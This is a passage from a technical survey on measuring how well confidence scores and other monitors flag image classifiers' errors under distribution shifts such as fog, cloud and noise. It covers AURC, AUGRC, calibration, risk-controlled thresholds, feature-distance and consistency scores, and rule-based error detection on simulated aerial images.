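The last column shows the generalised risk, which is the number of accepted errors divided by all four boxes instead of by the accepted ones. Its average is the area under the generalised risk-coverage curve (AUGRC), which is 0.25 here. If one prediction is drawn at random to set the confidence threshold and a second is drawn at random from the full list, AUGRC is the probability that the second is wrong and gets accepted. In the example, this happens for 4 of the 16 possible pairs.

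### Better accuracy with a worse ranking

AURC and AUGRC both combine the model's accuracy with the monitor's ranking, so a model can have a better score and a worse monitor. Call the detector above model A, and suppose model B's four predictions are correct, wrong, correct and correct:

| | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Best possible AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 0.75 | 0.333 | 0.208 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
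| Model B | 75% | 0.33 | 0.271 | 0.063 | 0.208 | 0.188 |

Model B assigns its only error higher confidence than two of its three correct predictions, so its confidence scores separate errors from correct predictions worse than chance. Its AURC and AUGRC are still lower than model A's because it makes fewer errors.

Excess AURC is higher for the worse ranking in this case, but it still depends partly on accuracy. If model B's error dropped to third place, the model would have an AUROC of 0.67, still below model A's, but an excess AURC of 0.083, which is better than model A's.

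This matters for benchmarks with controlled shifts because the shift itself lowers accuracy. Consider a monitor that always ranks perfectly. With many predictions and an error rate of $r$, the selective risk stays at zero until the correct predictions run out at a coverage of $1-r$, and then rises to $r$. The area under this curve is

$$\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{best}} = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r).$$

If fog raises the error rate from 10% to 40%, even a perfect monitor's AURC gets about 18 times worse, rising from 0.005 to 0.094. Jaeger and colleagues report an AURC for softmax confidence of 0.0056 on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and 0.093 on corrupted ones, but these two numbers alone are not enough to tell how much of the rise comes from worse ranking.

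For this reason, *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) uses excess AURC as its main measure under shift, and also reports AUGRC and AUROC. It seems safest to report accuracy and AUROC next to any combined score, so readers can see which of the two changed.

### The case for scoring all failures together

Jaeger and colleagues argued for combined scores. They described four research fields that all aim to catch a classifier's errors but evaluate their methods differently. Researchers in misclassification detection report AUROC, and those in selective classification report risk and coverage, both mostly on images like the training data. Researchers in out-of-distribution detection test only on new classes and measure whether a method can tell that an image is unfamiliar. Those who study predictive uncertainty use scores that require class probabilities, so these scores can't evaluate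 monitors that output some other number.

A monitor in use will have to detect errors on familiar images, errors caused by covariate shift and errors on images of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues therefore asked that every method be tested on the same range of failures, that the target be the classifier's actual mistakes, and that the same score be used for every kind of monitor.

They object to using AUROC alone because some confidence methods alter the classifier's training and so change which errors it makes. A method that makes the classifier worse may add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. They give the real example of ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate whether the classifier is right. It had a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions made with random parts of the network switched off. But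 dropout also made the classifier more accurate. On CIFAR-100 its AURC was lower than ConfidNet's (0.067 against 0.073), so a user would meet fewer undetected errors with dropout.

The protocol still makes an exception for new classes, where Jaeger and colleagues exclude the classifier's errors on familiar images so that they do not obscure the result. A score pooled across shifts would also depend on the mix of failures, which the benchmark's designer chooses. Jaeger and colleagues avoid this by reporting each kind of shift separately, but that leaves no single overall score.

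Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, agree with joint evaluation but object to using a single confidence score. Their system accepts a prediction only if two scores pass separate thresholds, one for whether the image is familiar and one for whether the answer is likely to be correct. They extend F1 and AURC to this two-score setting. Using a second score helped clearly when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only a little when they were similar.

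Some of the advantage follows from the definition. The new F1 is the best value over all pairs of thresholds, so it can't be lower than the best value with one threshold. Finding that pair also requires the test labels. The comparison would be more convincing if both thresholds came from source data.

### Confident errors and the criticism of AURC

A year after Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC, three of the four co-wrote a paper against it, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024). The paper argues that selective risk, which measures how often accepted predictions are wrong, is suitable at one fixed threshold but should not be averaged over many. Selective risk is useful to someone who receives an accepted prediction, but a developer comparing whole systems wants to know how often any incoming image, including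 those the system would have withheld, leads to an undetected error.

AURC gives confident errors more weight than AUGRC does. In AURC, an error at rank $t$ adds $1/k$ to the selective risk at every step $k$ from $t$ onwards, which is large when few predictions have been accepted. In the example with four boxes, the error at rank 2 contributes (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4)/4 = 0.271 of the total AURC of 0.333, and the error at rank 4 contributes 0.063. In AUGRC, every accepted error adds $1/N$ at each step, so the two errors contribute 3/16 and 1/16.

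Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derived the exact weight for very large datasets. If a share $G$ of all predictions has confidence no higher than the error's, the error has a weight of

$$\alpha = -\ln(1-G),$$

where the average weight is 1. An error in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, and one at the boundary of the top 1% has a weight of 4.6, nearly seven times as much. The weight has no upper limit. In AUGRC the ratio between these two errors is about two.

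Traub and colleagues found that one method on CIFAR-10 had a more accurate classifier and a better ranking than another, but a worse AURC. A handful of very confident errors, out of 446 in total, caused this. The researchers inspected those images and found that they were ambiguous or mislabeled.

Controlled shifts can make the official label doubtful, as with cartoon-style images or fog that hides the object. If the classifier stays confident on such images, AURC weights the resulting errors heavily.

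AUGRC also has a direct relation to AUROC. With accuracy $a$ and many predictions,

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 .$$

The second term is what remains with a perfect ranking, so subtracting it isolates the cost of ranking mistakes. Raising either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always lowers AUGRC, which is not true of AURC. (The formula gives 0.188 for the four boxes instead of 0.25. The gap is $(1-a)/(2N)$, which is negligible for thousands of predictions.)

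The choice of measure changes conclusions. When Traub and colleagues rescored 13 confidence methods, the top three changed on five of six datasets. The ConfidNet example still holds, since dropout also has the lower AUGRC on both CIFAR datasets.

AUGRC looks like the better default for comparing methods, especially where some labels are doubtful. Selective risk at 10% coverage is still useful for an operator who will accept only the most confident tenth of predictions, because a single confident error affects it a lot. Some studies, including *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026), report both areas.

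AURC and AUGRC usually treat all errors as equally bad. *UtilityBench* (2026), which evaluates language models, proves that two systems with errors at the same positions in their confidence rankings have the same AURC and excess AURC, even if one system's errors are far more serious. The same is true of AUGRC when it scores each prediction as 0 (correct) or 1 (wrong). Scoring errors by severity would fix this, provided that someone can say how much worse it is to mistake a person for a bush than a bus for a truck.

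### Calibration

A calibrated model is right on about 80% of the predictions to which it gives a confidence of 0.8. To measure this, researchers group predictions into bins by confidence and compare each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b \rvert .$$

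If the four boxes are split into two bins at a confidence of 0.7, the upper bin has an average confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.5, a gap of 0.35. The lower bin has an average confidence of 0.55 and the same accuracy, a gap of 0.05. The ECE is 0.20. With a separate bin for every box it would be 0.45, so the ECE depends on the number of bins, particularly for small test sets.

For error detection, the Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and it requires no bins. (The version for classifiers adds up the squared differences over all class probabilities.) For the four boxes, the error-detection score is (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.4² + 0.5²)/4 = 0.265. Lower is better for both measures.

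Good calibration does not require any ability to pick out the errors. This table keeps the same four boxes (correct, wrong, correct, wrong) and changes only their confidences:

| Confidences | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.265 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 0.99, 0.97, 0.98, 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.475 | 0.466 |

The scores in the middle row are perfectly calibrated, since half of the boxes are correct, but they are useless for deciding which boxes to discard. They even have a better Brier score than the original confidences. The scores in the last row are badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 0.975 would separate every correct box from every wrong one.

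Measures based only on ranking can miss a loss of calibration. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tests models that find shadows in overhead images on new geographic areas. The gap in AURC was 0.136 with the usual scoring, which counts each pixel as right or wrong, and 0.315 with cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The paper concludes that the usual AURC reveals less than half of the damage. That ratio is hard to interpret because cross-entropy has no upper limit and the two gaps are in different units. But the usual AURC cannot detect a change in confidence that leaves the ranking unchanged.

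### Thresholds after the shift

Flagging errors in practice requires choosing a threshold. A common method is to take labelled source data that the model did not train on and find the lowest threshold at which, say, at most 5% of accepted predictions are wrong. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, this requires scores that rank predictions well, but the scores need not be calibrated. After a shift, the threshold may no longer keep the error rate within the chosen limit, even if the ranking is as good as before.

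Suppose a threshold accepts 80% of a model's correct predictions and 20% of its wrong ones, and that fog changes neither figure. All that changes is the model's error rate, from 10% to 40%:

| | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 74% | 0.02/0.74 = 2.7% |
| Fog | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | 56% | 0.08/0.56 = 14.3% |

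The threshold meets the 5% target comfortably in clear weather but misses it by a wide margin in fog, even though the AUROC is the same in both. If fog also makes some wrong predictions more confident, the threshold misses the target by even more.

Statistical risk control chooses the threshold more carefully but does not solve this problem. In Gogulapati's study of CIFAR-10, the method counts the errors among the accepted images in a labelled calibration set for each candidate threshold, then computes an upper bound on the true error rate that allows for sampling error. It picks the threshold that accepts the most images while keeping the bound below the target.

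The bound depends on the amount of data. For a single threshold and 95% confidence, certifying a 5% error rate requires at least 59 accepted images with no errors. Gogulapati compared 315 combinations of method, threshold and calibration size. Requiring all the bounds to hold at once raises the minimum to 171 images. With 250 calibration images, two of the five methods could not certify any threshold.

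With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, a threshold on entropy (a measure of how evenly the softmax probabilities are spread) accepted 84.8% of the test images. The observed error rate was 2.05%. A gap this large is normal because the bound is deliberately conservative, but it does not guarantee that the error rate will stay below the target on foggy images.

The guarantee assumes the calibration images and future images are independent draws from the same distribution. It also assumes the developer fixed the model, confidence scores and candidate thresholds before looking at the calibration labels. A distribution shift violates the first assumption by definition, and test-time adaptation violates the second because it keeps changing the model. Gogulapati tested only clean images and made no claim about shifted ones.

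Jaeger and colleagues tested such thresholds on shifted images, using ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. The thresholds kept the error rate close to or below the target on ordinary test images, but the guarantees began to fail on corrupted ones, starting with the least strict thresholds. A stricter threshold can therefore still meet the target under some shift, but choosing how strict to make it requires knowing roughly how severe the shift will be.

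## How well confidence flags errors as the shift grows

A threshold chosen on clear images can fail in fog even if the monitor still ranks correct predictions above wrong ones as well as before. In practice, the ranking usually gets worse too. The standard method ranks predictions by softmax confidence, and researchers have proposed many replacements and additions that use other information from the model.

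### Four kinds of signal

Softmax confidence, entropy and the margin (the gap between the two highest raw class scores) all depend on the raw class scores alone, and they often rank images in nearly the same order. On the CIFAR-10 test set used by Gogulapati, the rank correlation between entropy and softmax confidence rounded to 1.000.

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several models trained from different random starting points. If one model gives "car" a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.2, the average is 0.55, so disagreement lowers the confidence. Monte Carlo dropout approximates this with a single network.

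Distance scores measure how far an image's features are from those of training images, often only the ones from the predicted class, and flag the prediction if the distance is large. The network computes these features just before the raw class scores.

Consistency scores come from editing the image slightly, for example by blurring it or rotating it by two degrees, and running the model again. If the prediction changes, it counts as doubtful.

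### How an error comes to look confident

Suppose a classifier separates cars from trucks with a single feature $u$, and the raw score for "car" exceeds the one for "truck" by $4u$. The softmax confidence is then $1/(1+e^{-4|u|})$. A car in clear weather has $u = 1$, and fog pushes $u$ down:

| Fog | $u$ | Prediction | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | Car | 0.98 |
| Light | 0.2 | Car | 0.69 |
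| Moderate | −0.2 | Truck (wrong) | 0.69 |
| Heavy | −1.0 | Truck (wrong) | 0.98 |

Confidence measures how far an image is from the boundary between the classes, whichever side it is on. In moderate fog, the image of a car misclassified as a truck is still close to the boundary, so a confidence threshold of 0.7 would flag the error. Heavy fog moves the image far into the truck region, where the wrong answer has as much confidence as the right answer had in clear weather.

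The other signals can help only in some versions of this case. Suppose the network also computes a feature $v$ that has no effect on the class scores and is near 0 in all clear training images. If heavy fog raises $v$ to 3, a distance score can flag the error. If $v$ stays near 0, the foggy car has the same features as an ordinary truck, and no score computed from these features can distinguish them. A small edit that changes $u$ by 0.3 would flip the prediction in moderate fog but not in heavy fog. An ensemble helps if some members rely on features that fog affects differently.

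### Early comparisons

Model confidence is known to become less reliable as image corruption grows more severe. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested uncertainty estimates on shifted data in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. According to Lehmann and colleagues' summary, temperature scaling, a standard way of recalibrating a model, worked on ordinary test images but often failed under even moderate shift.

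Jaeger and colleagues put their call for joint scoring into practice with a large comparison called FD-Shifts, which covered several kinds of shift:

- **Corruption.** They applied the corruptions of Hendrycks and Dietterich to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.
- **New subclasses.** In CIFAR-100, for example, they trained on broad categories with one member class left out, then tested on the missing class. Three other datasets supplied shifts of this kind, including microscope images of tissue and wildlife photographs from automatic cameras.
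- **New classes.** They tested on images from other datasets, or withheld 40% of the classes during training.

Jaeger and colleagues compared methods including softmax confidence, entropy, Monte Carlo dropout with 50 passes per image, ConfidNet, and DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra option to abstain. They kept the architecture and training procedure the same across methods, with some exceptions. Softmax confidence performed best overall.

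That result used AURC, and a later rescoring by Traub and colleagues changed the leading methods on most datasets, so the exact ranking is not very reliable. The broader finding has held up better. Shin and Kim compared softmax confidence with 18 existing alternatives under 77 shifted conditions. On the three models in their main comparison, only one alternative ever had a higher average AUROC than softmax confidence, by 0.0002.

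### Sixteen encoders under cloud, noise and blur

Softmax confidence is the best available score, but that does not make it reliable. Lehmann and colleagues measured how it changes with severity in 16 encoders, which are networks that turn images into features. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was left untrained as a baseline. The researchers kept the encoders fixed and trained a small classifier on top of each, using clean images from four datasets. For five segmentation datasets, they trained a small decoder instead.

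They then corrupted the test images at five levels. Synthetic cloud covered about 20% of the pixels at level 1 and the whole image at level 5. Motion blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels, and sensor noise combined photon noise with noise from the electronics. (The segmentation tests left out cloud, because cloud was itself a label in one of the datasets.)

The results for the classification datasets show accuracy and calibration collapsing together:

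| Condition | Mean accuracy, all encoders | ECE, trained on satellite or aerial images | ECE, trained on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 66% | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, level 5 | 47% | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 15% | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, level 5 | 8% | 0.74 | 0.55 |

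Almost every encoder was overconfident, and more so at higher severity. At noise level 3, the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images must have averaged around 80% confidence, although only about 15% of their predictions were correct.

Lehmann and colleagues used Kendall's $\tau$ to compare the ranking of encoders on clean images with their ranking under shift. It is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. Between clean images and cloud level 3, $\tau$ was 0.39 for accuracy, so about 70% of pairs kept their order. For ECE it was 0.07, little better than chance. Under sensor noise at level 3, $\tau$ was only 0.05 even for accuracy. In segmentation, $\tau$ for calibration under noise fell from 0.57 at level 1 to about 0.05 at level 3.

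These values are imprecise because they come from only 16 encoders, but the decay appeared in all three kinds of corruption. Part of the instability in calibration was probably unavoidable, because the clean ECE values differed little, ranging from 0.020 to 0.064. The rankings at cloud levels 3 and 5 agreed much better ($\tau = 0.72$ for ECE), which suggests that a test under moderate cloud is more useful for choosing an encoder than another test on clean images.

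### Withholding the least confident tenth

Lehmann and colleagues also measured how much accuracy an operator would gain by withholding the least confident 10% of predictions. The gain shrank to zero as severity rose and became slightly negative for a few encoders. They conclude that withholding predictions cannot avoid confident errors.

Some of this decline is arithmetic. If a model is right 15% of the time, even a perfect monitor that withholds only wrong predictions raises accuracy to just 0.15/0.90 = 16.7%. Excess AURC gives a fuller picture, but it needs a reference point too, because its value for a random ranking depends on accuracy. With accuracy $a$ and many predictions, that value is $-a \ln a$. Applying both formulas to the mean accuracies gives:

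| | Clean | Cloud, level 3 | Cloud, level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy | 84% | 34% | 15% |
| Largest possible gain from withholding 10% | 9.3 points | 3.8 points | 1.7 points |
| Observed excess AURC | 0.038 | 0.187 | 0.201 |
| Excess AURC of a random ranking | 0.146 | 0.367 | 0.285 |
| Observed as a share of random | 26% | 51% | 71% |

The last row is 0% for a perfect ranking and 100% for a useless one. Its values are approximate because they use averages over encoders and datasets. They support the claim that confidence gets worse at finding errors under cloud, independently of the fall in accuracy. But they also suggest that confidence was still fairly informative at level 3, and that withholding only 10% of predictions was far too little when two thirds were wrong.

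### Features that do not move enough

The encoders trained on satellite or aerial images were no more accurate under corruption than the others, but they were more overconfident. To look for the cause, Lehmann and colleagues measured how similar the arrangement of a set of images in feature space was before and after corruption, with 1 meaning the same arrangement. The similarity averaged about 0.82 for the encoders trained on satellite or aerial images and 0.61 for those trained on photographs.

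This suggests a second way for confident errors to arise. In the car example, fog moves the features into the wrong region. Here, the corruption removes information the classifier needs but changes the features too little for confidence to fall. For encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, about 14% of test images had above-median movement in feature space, confidence above 0.9 and a wrong prediction. For encoders trained on photographs, about 6% did.

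The evidence for this mechanism is only correlational. One encoder, Panopticon, had rigid features (a similarity of 0.79) but had the lowest rate of these confident errors, at 3%. The two groups also differ in architecture, size and training recipe, any of which could contribute. For example, training on photographs often includes blurred and recoloured images, which may help those models respond sensibly to corruption.

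### Recalibration, ensembles and a Gaussian process

Temperature scaling divides every raw class score by a number $T$ before the softmax. Developers choose $T$ using labelled images so that confidence fits the observed accuracy. With raw scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in the top class from 0.66 to 0.50.

Lehmann and colleagues chose $T$ on 400 clean images per dataset. Scaling with this $T$ raised the mean ECE at cloud level 3 from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders trained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for those trained on photographs. The ECE of Swin-Tiny, the best-calibrated encoder under cloud, rose by 0.069 from about 0.09. This is probably because its confidences were too low on clean images, so the scaling raised them, although they needed lowering under cloud.

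Even a temperature that suited the cloudy images would do little for error detection. With two classes, dividing by $T$ cannot change the order of the confidences at all, and with more classes it mostly swaps predictions that were already close. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found the same average AUROC of 0.876 with and without temperature scaling on four clean datasets. (Lowering confidence only on the cloudy images in a mixed stream would change the order, but that requires recognising which images are cloudy.)

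Ensembles can change the ranking, because their members may disagree about some images and not others. Lehmann and colleagues trained an ensemble of five classifiers on each encoder's features. At cloud level 3, ensembling lowered ECE by 0.093 for the OlmoEarth base encoder, but changed ECE by 0.03 or less for every encoder trained on photographs. For the Prithvi encoder, ensembling helped slightly at level 3 but made results worse at level 5. Kalita and Singh also trained five classifiers on shared features, and the AUROC on clean images rose only from 0.851 to 0.854.

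In both experiments, all five ensemble members use the same features. If cloud makes the features of a forest image resemble those of a lake, all five classify it as a lake. Separately trained networks can differ more in their predictions, so these results should not be taken as evidence against ensembles of such networks.

Lehmann and colleagues' third repair was a Gaussian process, which replaces the single fitted classifier with a distribution over many classifiers that fit the training data. It roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy, but tripled it on clean images, from 0.036 to 0.108. The first version also gave unstable results for several encoders and needed retuning. It isn't clear that the Gaussian process detected the cloud, because a method that lowers confidence on all images would also improve calibration when accuracy collapses and worsen it when accuracy holds.

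### Adding feature distance to confidence

Several papers from 2026 add another signal to softmax confidence. Gogulapati's ShiftGuard adds the distance between an image's features and the average features of its predicted class. It combines this distance with softmax confidence and entropy in a logistic regression fitted on 1,000 labelled images.

Adding distance made error detection worse. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the AUROC was 0.923 for softmax confidence, 0.822 for distance and 0.881 for all three signals together. Among the 5,000 most trusted predictions, 8 were wrong when ranked by entropy and 34 when ranked by the three-signal score. Despite its worse ranking, the three-signal score was slightly better calibrated than the same regression without distance (an ECE of 0.019 against 0.026).

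Gogulapati suggests that most correct predictions have confidences so close to 1 that a noisy distance signal easily changes their ranking. The study used only clean images, one network, one training run and a very simple distance measure, so it shows only that adding a signal can make error detection worse.

Shin and Kim designed their detector, Canary, to avoid this kind of harm. They argue that ordinary feature distances mostly repeat what softmax confidence already contains, because the classifier was trained to separate classes along the same directions. Canary works in four steps:

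1. It removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most (fewer for small networks) and keeps the remainder.
2. It measures the distance from this remainder to its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. It converts both the distance and the softmax confidence to percentiles among correctly classified validation images, which gives the scores $s_r$ and $s_m$.
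4. It combines them as $w \ln s_m + (1-w) \ln s_r$, with the weight $w$ chosen on clean validation images.

The chosen weight on softmax confidence was between 0.70 and 0.95, so the distance makes only small corrections. The 77 test conditions for each model were the 75 in ImageNet-C, plus ImageNet-R (paintings, cartoons and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs that researchers picked because classifiers get them wrong). These are the average AUROC values for three of the five main models:

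| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.494 | 0.525 | 0.684 |
| Distance to class centre (Mahalanobis) | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| Canary | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

How well distance alone flagged errors depended heavily on the architecture. The Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction, did fairly well on ConvNeXt-B but worse than random on ViT-B/16.

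Canary matched or beat softmax confidence on excess AURC in 382 of 385 combinations of model and condition, 375 of which came from ImageNet-C. This count makes the gains look larger than they were, because an improvement of 0.0002 counts as much as a large one. The average gain in AUROC was 0.009 on EfficientNet-B4 and less than 0.001 on ViT-B/16.

Canary's gain over softmax confidence shrinks or disappears where softmax confidence already ranks predictions well. Shin and Kim compared two versions of ViT-B/16 that differed only in their final training. Canary raised AUROC by 0.0042 on the version with the weaker softmax ranking and by 0.0008 on the other. On a larger transformer, it fell very slightly behind softmax confidence in 11 of 77 conditions. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, it gained 0.004 and 0.001 on two networks, and an existing distance-based method did better on both.

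Gains were larger on some natural shifts, such as 0.019 for the Swin-B model on ImageNet-R. But on ImageNet-A, where ResNet-50's softmax confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, close to chance, Canary raised the AUROC only to 0.556. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot detect an error if the shifted image has features typical of the wrong class, as with the foggy car that looks like an ordinary truck.

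### Testing predictions with small edits

Kalita and Singh applied six mild edits to each image: a small rotation, a brightness change, a contrast change, added noise, blur and JPEG compression. Their consistency score gives equal weight to how often the predicted class stays the same and how little the confidence changes.

They also proved why this mostly repeats the information in the margin. If an edit changes the raw scores by a vector $\Delta$, it can flip the prediction only if

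$$\text{margin} \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert .$$

If the raw scores are 2.0 for car and 1.0 for truck, the margin is 1. The smallest change that closes it lowers the car score by 0.5 and raises the truck score by 0.5, and has length $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2} = 1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$. Whether a prediction flips therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on the size of the change. For consistency to add information, edits would have to affect wrong predictions differently from correct ones with the same raw scores. On clean images they barely did. Among predictions with similar margins, the size of the change identified errors with an AUROC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance.

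The consistency score was worse than softmax confidence on clean images in every model family. For convolutional networks with frozen features, its AUROC was 0.819, compared with 0.876 for softmax confidence, and it took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. For 14 networks trained directly on CIFAR-10, the gap was only 0.016. On those networks, averaging the probabilities over flipped and slightly moved copies of the image beat softmax confidence, with an AUROC of 0.939 against 0.920. The extra passes may therefore be more useful for improving the probabilities than for counting disagreements, although averaging brought no gain on another set of 13 models.

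A wrong prediction can stay the same under most edits to an image. On retinal scans, a ResNet-50 classified only 62% of images correctly, but its predictions stayed the same under 93% of the edits. Even if only wrong predictions had changed, they would on average have stayed the same under nearly four of the five edits that altered the image. (The rotation had no effect on these small scans.) The mix of diseases in the test set differed from that in the training set, and correcting for this removed about 40% of the gap between accuracy and consistency.

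Consistency did help in two settings where the original output was misleading. On CIFAR-10 images with noise-type corruptions, it detected errors better than the margin, and its advantage was larger when the model was more overconfident. It also detected adversarial attacks, which are deliberate pixel changes meant to cause an error. When attacks changed each pixel by at most 2 out of 255 brightness levels, consistency separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83. Softmax confidence scored 0.37 because it tended to be higher for attacked images than for clean ones. Blurring or compressing an image can disrupt these finely tuned changes and reveal the attack.

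An attacker who knows about the consistency check can evade it by also making the wrong prediction stable, though far fewer of these attacks succeed. Fog and cloud do not adapt to the monitor, but developers would still need to know roughly which shift to expect, because the advantage that Kalita and Singh found under noise did not carry over to kinds of shift absent from the detector's training data.

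## Learned error rules on simulated aerial weather

Softmax confidence, feature distances and consistency scores all come from the model itself. Developers can also look for visible signs that a prediction is implausible, such as a "pedestrian" box that overlaps a vehicle, and learn from data which signs tend to accompany errors. Ngu and colleagues tested this idea on MDS-A (Multiple Distribution Shift – Aerial), a set of simulated drone images they made for research on error detection and adaptation.

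### The images

The images come from AirSim, the simulator also used for SimD3. A virtual drone took them from random positions in a simulated city, with its camera pointing straight down. The team sorted the objects into four classes: pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction.

| Sets | Images in each | Boxes in each | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 training sets | 1,000 | 11,099 to 13,320 | None, or one strong effect (dust, fog, maple leaves, rain or snow) |
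| 6 hold-out sets | 100 | 1,077 to 1,406 | Same as the matching training set |
| 3 mixed test sets | 1,000 | 11,117 to 12,558 | Several effects, which can be strong at the same time |

In each of the five training sets with weather, Ngu and colleagues set one effect to a high intensity and the others to low intensities, so a "fog" image may also contain a little snow or dust.

This design keeps the city, camera angle, classes and detector architecture the same while the weather changes. If a detector does well on its hold-out set and badly on a mixed set, the weather is the likely cause. All six detectors are tested on the same mixed images, so differences between their results come from their training, including chance differences between training runs.

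The mixed sets vary several weather effects at once, so the design does not show which one caused a given error. It also has no graded severity levels like those in ImageNet-C. Because the drone's positions were random, the mixed images have no clear-weather counterparts for comparison.

### Six detectors away from their own weather

Ngu and colleagues trained one detector on each training set. All six were DeTR models, which use a transformer network to predict every box in an image at once. According to the dataset's web page, Arizona State University's *Error Correction through Multimodal Interpretable Meta Conditions*, they shared the same settings, including 500 passes through the training data. These are their F1 scores:

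| Training weather | Own weather | Test Set 1 | Test Set 2 | Test Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.41 |
| Snow | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Dust | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Maple leaves | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Rain | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| Fog | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Every detector did worse on the mixed sets, and Test Set 2 was by far the hardest. The detector trained without weather had the largest drop in score, although its score in its own conditions was similar to the others'. The five detectors trained with weather were nearly tied on Test Sets 1 and 2. This may be because their training images contained small amounts of the other effects, so none of the weather in the mixed sets was entirely new to them.

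The Fréchet Inception Distance between training and test images predicted detector performance poorly here. Ngu and colleagues single out the fog training set as especially far from the test images, at 73.3, but the fog detector scored within 0.02 of the other weather-trained detectors on Test Sets 1 and 2.

### Conditions and rules

An error detection rule (EDR) marks a prediction of a given class as a likely error when at least one of a set of conditions holds. Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, write such a rule as

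$$\text{error}(\omega) \leftarrow \text{pred}_i(\omega) \wedge \bigvee_{j \in DC_i} \text{cond}_j(\omega),$$

where $\omega$ is the prediction under test, $\text{pred}_i(\omega)$ means that the model assigned it to class $i$, and $DC_i$ is the set of conditions chosen for that class. The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ means that any one of the conditions is enough.

People write the candidate conditions, and an algorithm picks the useful ones for each class. Ngu and colleagues give two examples for MDS-A. One checks whether the colours inside a box are green, presumably for the nature class, and the other checks that pedestrians and vehicles do not overlap. In later work on the same dataset, Leiva and colleagues describe hand-written conditions that compare a box's area with its class average or check whether a pedestrian's box is centred on the street.

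A rule gives a reason that a person can check, unlike a confidence score. For example, an operator can see that the system discarded a box because a "pedestrian" overlapped a car. But a rule gives only a yes or no, so it can't rank the remaining predictions.

### How the algorithm chooses conditions

The algorithm, called DetRuleLearn, tries to raise the precision of a class without lowering its recall by more than a limit $\epsilon$, which the developer sets. For a class with $N$ predictions, precision $P$ and recall $R$, it works as follows:

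1. Start with an empty set of conditions.
2. List every unused condition that could join the set without the whole set flagging more than $\epsilon N P / R$ correct predictions.
3. From that list, add the condition that brings the number of flagged wrong predictions to its highest value.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

In the step 2 limit, $NP$ is the number of correct predictions, and dividing it by $R$ gives the number of real objects of that class. With 80 real vehicles and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the rule may flag at most 8 correct vehicle boxes, so recall falls by at most 8/80 = 0.1.

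Here is an invented example. A detector draws 100 vehicle boxes, 60 of them correct, in scenes with 80 real vehicles. Its precision is 0.60, its recall 0.75 and its F1 0.67. There are four candidate conditions:

| Condition | Wrong boxes flagged | Correct boxes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A: overlaps a pedestrian | 16 | 4 |
| B: mostly green | 10 | 3 |
| C: unusual size | 20 | 12 |
| D: touches the edge of the image | 1 | 15 |

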